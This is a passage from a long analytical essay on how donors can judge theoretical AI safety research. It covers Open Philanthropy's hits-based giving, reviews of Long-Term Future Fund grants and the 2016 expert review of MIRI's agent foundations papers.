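Real agendas do not produce results at a fixed annual rate, and a sound agenda that needs long preparation may produce nothing early on. The assumed rates are also guesses, often made by the researchers themselves. A group with no results after five years may be right that nobody should have expected any, but that claim is much more credible if the group made it at the start.

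### Warning signs that an outsider can check

An outsider can look for the following signs by reading public documents and asking the group and its donors, mostly without needing to understand the proofs. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so several together are more worrying than one.

- The group cannot give a short, current account of how its latest results would help to make a real AI system safer.
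- Its papers solve subproblems, but later papers do not use the solutions on the larger problems that gave rise to them.
- Its theorems need more special conditions as the years pass, or its definitions exclude more of the cases it first set out to cover.
- Archived web pages and old grant proposals state aims that the group has since replaced without saying so or giving a reason.
- The group never wrote down, before starting, what would count as a milestone, roughly when to expect one, or what would make it stop.
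- Nearly all the praise for the work, and nearly all the use of it, comes from the group's own staff, former trainees and donors.
- Former staff and donors give reasons for leaving that the group has not answered.
- The case for renewing a grant rests on the years and money already spent, with little about what the next year's money would buy.

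## Hits-based giving: paying for research that will probably fail

A research agenda that will probably fail can still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy funds many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to justify the total spending. It calls this policy hits-based giving, and its grants to MIRI are one example. The policy makes accountability harder because a failed grant no longer shows that anyone made a mistake.

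### Karnofsky's case for risky grants

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and was running Open Philanthropy at the time, set out the policy in an April 2016 essay for the organization. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In his example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he would find them equally promising.

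Karnofsky expected that riskier grants would quite often be the better choice. Philanthropists don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can fund ideas that companies and governments avoid. Venture capitalists already count on a few big successes to cover many losses.

Karnofsky also gave three historical examples, which he chose for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops in the developing world, which many people believe set off the Green Revolution and saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, the scientists could not proceed until she gave them $40,000. American donors spent years building a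 conservative legal movement with no way of predicting whether it would succeed.

These are all success stories, a problem Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote. He argued there that a list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in those issues would have been fairly short, so he had not picked his examples from a huge number of possibilities. That only partly answers the objection, because a few donors may still have made a great many failed grants, and the argument depends on what those grants cost.

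### The demands he dropped and kept

Karnofsky tested the usual rules of grantmaking by asking whether each would have discouraged the biggest successes imaginable. He stopped requiring strong evidence, because ideas with good evidence have usually attracted other funders already. He also would not defer to expert opinion, though he thought it a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with him. Staff did not have to justify a grant fully in writing, because he feared that requirement would make them avoid good grants that were hard to explain. They wrote an internal case for the decision-makers, which other staff later turned into a public account.

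Karnofsky was also unwilling to give very high priority to avoiding conflicts of interest. He shared a house with friends who had similar views about giving, and he argued that barring friends from advising him or seeking grants would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Staff had to disclose such connections to decision-makers, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues with no ties to the applicant. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded, which made these safeguards harder for outsiders to check.

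Staff still had to consider how important and neglected a problem was, whether anyone could make progress on it, and how much harm a misguided project might do. They needed deep knowledge of the field, or a trusted adviser who had it. The public account of a grant was supposed to give the main arguments on each side and the premises that mattered most, even if the account would not convince a sceptic.

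Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision, because he thought a compromise among many would rarely produce an extraordinary grant. He and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant, but they aimed to question staff less as trust grew, so that eventually the best-informed person would largely decide. Karnofsky also preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no conditions, as in a general support grant, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit.

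Most of these checks happen before a grant is made, and they are less useful for recognising a mistake afterwards. In Karnofsky's ideal case, a trusted staff member is excited about someone with "an unusual perspective and approach that few others appreciate". An agenda that has drifted for years might also fit this description, since its admirers too may be few and well informed.

### A portfolio of 20 grants

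The rule behind hits-based giving is to fund a project if

p × V > C

where p is its probability of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost. Suppose a foundation makes 20 separate grants of $1 million. It believes that each has a 5% chance of producing something worth $40 million, and no value otherwise. The table compares this belief with a less favourable possibility, that the true chance is only 1%.

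| | True chance 5% | True chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of each $1 million grant | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Expected value of all 20, which cost $20 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 36% | 82% |

In expectation, the foundation doubles its money if it is right and loses 60% of it if the true chance is 1%. But even if it is right, all 20 grants will fail more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ is about 0.36), so total failure is only weak evidence against the strategy. If the foundation's board starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely and then sees all 20 grants fail, it should still think there is about a 30% chance that the strategy was good.

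A longer record would help, because after 100 failures and no success, the chance that the foundation had the good strategy would fall below 2%. A funder of many small projects may accumulate a record that long, but Arb Research's survey found only nine main agendas in AI safety theory. A donor to theory may therefore have to decide whether to continue long before the record is informative.

### A defence that fits every failure

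Critics object that hits-based giving can excuse anything, since its supporters expected failure. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small, speculative grants, including to people working on AI safety. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Review of Past Grants*, questioned one from July 2022 that gave a company $100,000 to develop and market a video game explaining the shutdown-button problem, which MIRI had worked on.

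The grant's main evaluator replied in the discussion of *Review of Past Grants* that the grant looked bad in retrospect, because the company did not seem to have done much with the money. But the evaluator said that early projects of this kind usually produce nothing, like most venture capital investments. The evaluator added that the fund had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful and good opportunities were hard to find, and would probably not make it again.

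The comparison with venture capital holds for the failure rate, but a venture fund eventually sells its shares and its investors learn whether the winners covered the losses, while a charity's donors receive no such figure. In the same discussion, people disagreed about the value of an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety work because of it. Another knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it and guessed that it would have been worth at least $100,000.

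Supporters of hits-based giving can answer that donors should judge the whole portfolio, not individual failures. That is the right standard, but someone has to apply it. One commenter proposed that funders label their hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could pick convenient examples later, and suggested spending about 2% of a fund's money on an outside evaluator. Without something like this, funders can use the portfolio standard to excuse each failure while nobody evaluates the portfolio as a whole.

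### Guessed probabilities

In the invented portfolio, a grant breaks even if its chance of success is 2.5%. A grantmaker who is sure that a project is a long shot may have no idea whether its chance is 1% or 5%, yet the decision depends on which it is. Choosing among projects makes the problem worse, because a funder who picks those with the highest estimates will tend to pick the ones it has overestimated. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, acknowledged that hits-based giving depends on a large number of judgment calls.

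Open Philanthropy's staff often attach forecasts to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these forecasts, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Those 743 had an average Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so Open Philanthropy's forecasts were only modestly better than always answering 50%.

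The main weakness was in telling likely events from unlikely ones. The stated probabilities were fairly realistic on average, except that events given more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of these. Forecasts averaging 6% came true 12% of the time, so staff were, if anything, too pessimistic about long shots.

That gives limited support to a 5% estimate for a research breakthrough. Only 13% of the forecasts were for four or more years ahead, and Prieto's examples include near-term events such as hiring staff. Others were about approval, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant or whether a trusted expert would think well of the work. A forecast of approval can come true while an agenda drifts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past attempts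 to predict ten or more years ahead, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score.

Prieto also warned that the people who made the forecasts usually scored them, and might unconsciously have resolved doubtful cases in their own favour. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman makes a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He compares it to a three-year-old who was supposed to earn stickers for good behaviour but covered the whole chart with them herself. The comparison is unfair to Prieto, who published an unflattering score and its weaknesses, but an outside scorer would still make such figures more convincing.

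### Bets that fail together

The 36% figure assumes that each grant succeeds or fails independently, which may be wrong for AI safety. Part of Christiano's case for ARC is his fear that most current alignment methods would fail together. Theoretical agendas can also share a weakness. For example, several might depend on whether theorems about idealised agents apply to the systems that companies build.

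Suppose the 20 invented projects share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each project still has a 5% chance of success and an expected value of $2 million. But the chance that all 20 fail is now about 56%, and extra grants based on the same assumption could never bring it below 50%.

This matters even to a funder who cares only about expected value, because a second solution to the same problem may add little to the first. Suppose the first success is worth $40 million and any further ones are worth nothing. Twenty independent projects have a 64% chance of at least one success, so together they are worth about $26 million in expectation, more than the $20 million they cost. The linked projects have a 44% chance, so they are worth about $18 million, less than they cost, even though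 each project is just as likely to succeed.

The remedy is to choose agendas that rest on different assumptions. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes such an approach, in which the funder spreads its AI grants across work that seems useful in many possible futures instead of relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. A donor could check how much the grants' assumptions differ by listing the one most likely to make each grant fail and counting how often the same one appears.

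### Small grants and stopping points

A funder can also limit its losses by starting small. Suppose the foundation gives each project in the original portfolio $200,000 first, and the other $800,000 only if no serious flaw appears. If this first stage exposes three-quarters of the projects that would fail, and never stops one that would succeed, the average cost per project falls from $1 million to $430,000, while the expected value is still $2 million. Staging also reduces losses if the foundation has overestimated the chance of success. If the true chance is 1%, the average loss per project falls from $600,000 to about $6,000.

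The saving depends on how many of the failing projects the first stage identifies. If it identifies only one in ten, the average cost is still about $920,000. Theoretical research is often closer to this case, because a year of work may produce some theorems but little evidence about whether they matter.

Small first grants also let a funder find out what there is to fund in a field, which it sometimes can't learn without making grants. Open Philanthropy calls this "giving to learn". In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that was then a student side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time in AI safety research.

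A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said in the discussion of *Review of Past Grants* that the video game grant had no staged payments, and that agreeing on concrete criteria for later payments could easily double the time needed to assess an application. The manager was also nervous about reclaiming money for poor progress unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress at the start. The extra effort may not be worthwhile for a small grant. For an agenda that might receive several million dollars over a decade, writing a page of reasons and stopping points takes little effort by comparison, and the next grantmaker can use it to check the agenda instead of relying on the previous grantmaker's enthusiasm.

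### Patient funding in the life sciences

A stopping rule can also end the rare project that would have succeeded. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and they advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it and had strong evidence within four years. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the results had come too late.

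In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether more patient funding leads to more breakthroughs. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that supported biologists for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once and let them change direction. Biologists who weren't renewed received two more years of funding while they looked for other money. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a particular project.

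The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed grants from NIH or other funders. The institute had not chosen its scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier work and circumstances resembled those of the Hughes scientists. They dropped 49 people who had no good match, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

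Hughes support was associated with 39% more papers overall, 55% more among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences, and about 97% more among the top 1%. The Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work. This is consistent with their taking more risks, and is harder to explain if the institute had simply picked better scientists. Their output did not start to diverge from the comparison group's until four or five years after the appointments, so a funder who compared the two groups after three years would have seen no benefit.

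Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that the institute was good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The Hughes scientists also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. The results may not apply to less exceptional researchers.

Unlike mission-funded researchers who are not judged by publication, the Hughes scientists had their papers reviewed. They published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, and the institute asked each to submit the best five to a panel of eminent outsiders. The first review was lenient, but about 16% lost their support. About 28% of those who remained lost theirs at the second, and this time their recent papers strongly affected the decision. The study is good evidence for giving researchers several years before a demanding review. It is much weaker evidence for waiting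 when no such review will follow, or when the researchers publish little that outsiders could judge.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants, two years later

There is much less evidence about grants closer to AI safety. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had happened to the people and projects that the fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019. The fund had explained its choices at the time. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), for example, gives reasons for the $875,150 paid to 21 recipients in that round. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23 against what he thought could be expected of them.

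| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, and these received about 40% of the money. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. It could equally show that the fund was too cautious, because if each grant had a 5% chance of enormous success, only about one of the 23 would be expected to succeed.

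The ratings show whether projects roughly achieved their purpose, not whether any was a hit. For example, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the grant's real value probably depended on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which was hard to measure. The table would look the same whether none of the eleven successes was a hit or one was worth more than the other 22 grants together.

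Sempere also designed his method to be quick and relied mostly on brief online searches. He published only two of his individual assessments, partly to avoid embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks. The grants he had very little information about had received 36% of the money, more than any other group. When he followed up some of them, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of visible results did not reliably mean that a grant had failed. People who had already done similar work did significantly better, which was the clearest pattern he found. This suggests that funders could test applicants inexpensively by seeing what they produce before paying them, though that would exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid.

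Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. Three years later, *Review of Past Grants* still objected that the fund's parent organisation reported what it paid out but not the results.

### Coefficient Giving's account of its own hits

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky. Safe grants would bring quick feedback, and risky ones would offer a possible benefit large enough to make up for lacking that feedback. He now thinks that grants of moderate risk, such as those for policy work and scientific research, can do as well as either. Some of his largest regrets were about funding neglected areas, including work on lead poisoning, too late.

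Berger still believes that an enormous possible benefit can more than make up for a funder learning little. This is arithmetically correct if the estimate of the benefit is roughly right. If the estimate is far too high, a funder that learns little will keep making the same mistake and keep using the imagined benefit to justify it.

Coefficient Giving's letter lists its biggest wins, and Berger admits that he had struggled for years to describe its record crisply. Some of the wins, such as well-tested health programmes, were not risky bets. The riskier bets he lists include early support for campaigns to build more housing and, from 2015, for AI safety. His main example in AI safety is MATS, which reports that more than 80% of its former trainees now work full-time in the field. Berger discloses that his wife recently joined its staff. The 80% figure is good evidence that the programme helped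 the field grow, which was one of the aims, but it doesn't show whether the trainees' research has made AI systems any safer.

Coefficient Giving has made more than 6,000 grants since 2014. The letter does not report how many early bets failed, what they cost or how large a success the funder had expected from them, so a reader cannot work out whether the hits have justified the cost of the other grants.

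## The 2016 expert review of MIRI's research

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can still ask experts to examine the work before funding it. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, when it recruited twelve technical reviewers to help decide how much to give MIRI. It had strong reservations about the research after the review but still gave MIRI $500,000. Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of finished papers. MIRI published its replies, along with predictions it had made before the papers were sent to reviewers.

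### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant agent foundations was to reducing the risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher would contribute. Because Paul Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, it also wanted to avoid older work he might have helped write. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

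| Work | Subject | Reviewers inside the process | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Programs that reason about programs like themselves | Two advisers | One |
| *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy, unfinished draft) | Probabilities for mathematical claims | Two advisers | Two |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical claims | Two advisers | Two |
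| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Probabilities for mathematical claims | Two advisers | Two |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Probabilities for mathematical claims | Christiano and Daniel Dewey | None |

Open Philanthropy said it had commissioned eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student), but its figures for each paper add up to only seven outside reviews. It had trouble finding anyone with the right background to review the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar.

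No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented it in person to Christiano and to Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and each wrote a review. The outside reviewers therefore never saw this result, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

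The two groups of reviewers had different jobs. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described them in an email that appears in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). Outsiders were to judge whether the reasoning was sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of topics such as reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead did not want them to judge the effect on AI risk. The advisers had to say how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit, and then how much the risk would fall if more work of this kind were done. This separated the questions of correctness, progress and relevance, and left relevance to people who had thought about AI safety.

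Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally he, Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. The most favourable are about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version also bases its decisions on proofs, the old one needs a reason to trust them. But Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for such proofs cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply certify a successor that reasons the same way.

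Fallenstein and Kumar built a prototype that gets round this for a limited number of steps. A program can reason about a successor that reasons about its own successor, and so on, but each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, and called the results "an important milestone". The reviewer estimated that roughly 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and recommended doing so next.

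One adviser thought this paper was probably the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, in which case the problem the paper addresses would hardly arise. The other adviser whose review was published had similar doubts but found the paper about as promising as other safety proposals. A journal could reasonably have accepted the paper on the outside review alone, but a funder also had to consider the advisers' objection.

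*Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* deal with what MIRI calls logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π. Someone who can't compute the digit would do better to assign it a probability of about 1/10. *Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm whose probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. For instance, the probabilities of two statements known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1.

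One outside reviewer did not see why the properties proved in the paper were the right ones to want. The algorithm's running time grows so fast that nobody could use it, and the reviewer suspected that a user who stopped it early would have no general way to tell how far its current answer was from its final one. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm did better than earlier methods. An adviser raised a question about safety, because the guarantee covers what a system will eventually believe and so allows it to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He defended the running time by arguing that the existing ideals of reasoning cannot be computed at all, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress.

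*Asymptotic Convergence* gives an algorithm for predicting the results of computations when those results arrive after longer and longer delays. The algorithm eventually predicts as well as the best of a set of forecasters, provided that one of them makes the best possible predictions. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on, and concluded that the theorem was unproved, though the proof could probably be repaired. Another complained that the arguments were generally loose and thought that any competent graduate student could get the main results "in a day or two". The reviewer who found the gaps estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly.

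MIRI accepted that the proof was lax, and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications. Only one of the three published reviews found the gaps, but that was enough to get the paper corrected. The adviser whose review of the paper was published had called its technical quality reasonable. The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why MIRI had not used a simple standard method, and Soares answered that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. MIRI wrote these replies after the grant decision, so they would have come too late to correct it if a similar misunderstanding had affected it.

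### The verdicts on relevance and progress

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems of 2026 all use deep learning, so this judgement matters more now than it did in 2016. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund. It called this conclusion particularly tentative, because some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

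Open Philanthropy was less tentative about MIRI's progress, which it considered limited. Both groups of reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers to judge the reviewed output as a whole, and got the impression that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

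The comparison covers only the five items, and that sample is weighted towards newer staff. It was a sensible way to find out what MIRI would gain by hiring more people, which a large grant would have paid for, but a less reliable guide to how far the whole agenda had come. Open Philanthropy also published its conclusions before the detailed reasoning, which it planned to add later, so readers could check most of the reviews but not how the people at the day-long meeting had weighed them.

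### Why MIRI still received $500,000

MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against this mainly because of doubts about the research. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose $500,000 partly for what the figure would signal. It expected to recommend similar amounts for strong academic researchers in the field, though not for the very strongest.

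Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money concerned the limits of the review. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, so it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge its work. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so he might have understood something they had missed. Other funders were also unlikely to support the work, even if it was better than it looked.

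The other reasons had less to do with the papers. MIRI had helped to define the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and had written about it in depth as early as 2001. It had also encouraged other researchers and helped to start other organisations. In May 2016 it had announced a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate this agenda more highly. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the considerable time its senior staff had spent on the review.

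The review therefore changed the size of the grant but could hardly have stopped it, because much of the case for making a grant did not depend on the research's quality. Open Philanthropy said openly that it had worked hard to understand the argument for MIRI's technical research and still doubted that the research was valuable.

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, because it thought its main questions would take longer to answer. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, when MIRI would probably need to show at least one of the following: a stronger and more easily checked case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or new benefits of some other kind. Writing this down in advance gave later grantmakers something to check. But "some other kind" could cover almost anything, so MIRI could meet the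 condition without improving the research that had caused the doubts.

### A prediction that fits either outcome

Before the papers went to reviewers, Beckstead asked Soares, who was running MIRI, to predict the reviews and to say which results would be informative. MIRI replied that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Soares gave a probability for each possible verdict but warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

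| Paper | Predicted outside verdict: bad / middling / good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important milestone |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Clear or reasonable argument, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little of value, with an inadequate proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Not published |

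Soares was mostly right about the general tone, and he correctly expected complaints that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. He was wrong to give Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good reception. He had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found gaps in a central proof.

Reviews that were accurately forecast can still be informative, but how informative depends on how likely they would have been if MIRI had been doing well. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when it has, and 95% of the time when it hasn't, a poor review lowers the donor's estimate only to about 46%. If real progress would leave them unimpressed only 30% of the time, the same review lowers it to 24%. On MIRI's view, bad reviews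 were weak evidence, but good ones would have been much stronger evidence, since even in the first case a favourable review would raise the estimate to 80%.

MIRI deserves some credit for saying this beforehand, because after a bad review it would have sounded like an excuse. But a group that expects competent strangers to be unimpressed by good work should propose another test that it could fail. Beckstead had invited Soares to do so if he thought the exercise was a waste of time. Soares's published reply contains forecasts but no alternative test, and Open Philanthropy said it could find no compelling one either. Soares hoped that MIRI's work would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving its problems or failing to, which is a fair test but takes years.

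The forecasts for the advisers did allow for a more informative result. Soares gave a 45% chance that they would consider *Inductive Coherence* good progress by MIRI's standards, and only a 15% chance that they would consider it bad. In the only published adviser review of that paper, the adviser doubted that it offered any insight that would carry over to real systems. The adviser did not use Soares's labels and admitted they might have misunderstood the result, so the review is only slight evidence against MIRI, but it is not the outcome Soares considered most likely.

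Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's senior researchers, objected in advance to using difficulty as a measure. He thought that any technique simple enough to carry over to a real AI system would probably look obvious afterwards to anyone who had not spent years on the problem. He took a hard-looking solution from MIRI as a sign that its researchers were still confused. He gave the example of a first proposal for making an AI system indifferent to its off switch, which had failed completely. He still counted it as progress because people who knew about it would see that the problem was open.

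This is a plausible account of how a new subject develops, and Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with this kind of contribution when it praised MIRI's early work on defining the problem. But it gives a reviewer little basis for judging the work. If an easy result may be deep and a hard one may be a sign of confusion, the reviewer has to rely on whether other people find the idea useful, and in 2016 few people outside MIRI could say.

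### The argument over how bad the reviews were

MIRI (2016) announced the grant in September and described the reviews as generally negative. It said most of the criticisms were reasonable or would take a longer conversation to resolve. But it was more confident than the reviewers that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction.

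Soares explained the connection in more detail in an online discussion that autumn. *Inductive Coherence* is about respecting logical relations between claims, and *Asymptotic Convergence* is about learning from statistical patterns, such as how often a digit appears in π. For MIRI, the important discovery was that the obvious way of doing either one interferes with the other. Soares did not dispute that the mathematics was easy, and said the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. But he thought the achievement was in stating the problem, whereas the reviewers had measured how hard the results were to prove once it had been stated.

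Soares had counted the two papers as a single result when he listed MIRI's best work. The funder reviewed them separately and left out another paper MIRI had offered, which solved an old puzzle in game theory about players who have to predict one another. Soares thought that paper would have impressed outside reviewers more, and put its chance of a good verdict above 40%. He said the funder had excluded it because it did not meet other criteria. Christiano had done part of the work behind it, so the funder may have excluded it to avoid a conflict of interest. If so, the conflict-of-interest rule kept one of MIRI's better papers out of the review.

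A sceptical donor replied that MIRI was making the review sound less damaging than it was. He could accept a funder's doubts about relevance, since nobody knew which approach would work, but he worried that experts had found the mathematics itself unimpressive. Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. If MIRI could not convince them, he thought it more likely that the research was weak than that the case for it was too hard to explain. If the case really was too hard to explain, he thought MIRI would resemble "a mystical tradition" more than a research group.

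Soares accepted part of the blame. He had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failures in AI systems the research would prevent, when he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and they found many misunderstandings. This supports MIRI's claim that its case was hard to convey. It also shows that simply asking the reviewer to explain the argument back could have exposed the problem much earlier.

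The donor bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the last. He lost, and the winner chose to give the money to MIRI.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave his annual donation to MIRI that year and knew many doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He could believe that the output matched that of some of the most talented Oxford students, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also thought that supervision helps most in an established field, where someone already knows what a good problem looks like. MIRI was trying to work out which problems to pose, and a well-posed problem may be easy to solve.

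Steinhardt, one of the advisers, answered that the reviewers had cared about this too, since several of their objections were about whether MIRI's definitions captured the motivating problem. Cotton-Barratt went back to the reviews and conceded the point. The remaining disagreement was about how to interpret MIRI's poor explanations. Cotton-Barratt gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its researchers had at first failed to convince him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. Open Philanthropy was more sceptical and thought that if MIRI could not explain the value of the work clearly, the work might not have much value.

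Both responses are reasonable, but Cotton-Barratt's argument needs a limit. A group that eventually explains one obscure idea has earned some patience for the next. But if a donor were as patient with every idea the group could not explain, the donor would never count poor communication against it.

The published review may also have affected other donors. MIRI's autumn fundraiser brought in about $589,000 against a target of $750,000, though later gifts made up the difference. The sceptical donor suspected that the review had discouraged people from giving. Soares mentioned other possible reasons, such as donors assuming that Open Philanthropy alone would now fund MIRI, and nobody established which explanation was right.

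### Dewey's doubts in 2017

Dewey published a fuller account of his views in 2017. He did not speak for Open Philanthropy as a whole, and said that some colleagues and advisers disagreed with parts of the account. He discussed "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that included all five reviewed items. Researchers in this area try to describe the basic elements of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, at first ignoring how much computing power those elements would need.

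Dewey thought the best case for MIRI's research went as follows. Advanced AI systems will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once the systems are capable enough. Designers who have no satisfactory account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. So they should develop that account first. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he disagreed that MIRI's kind of theory would help.

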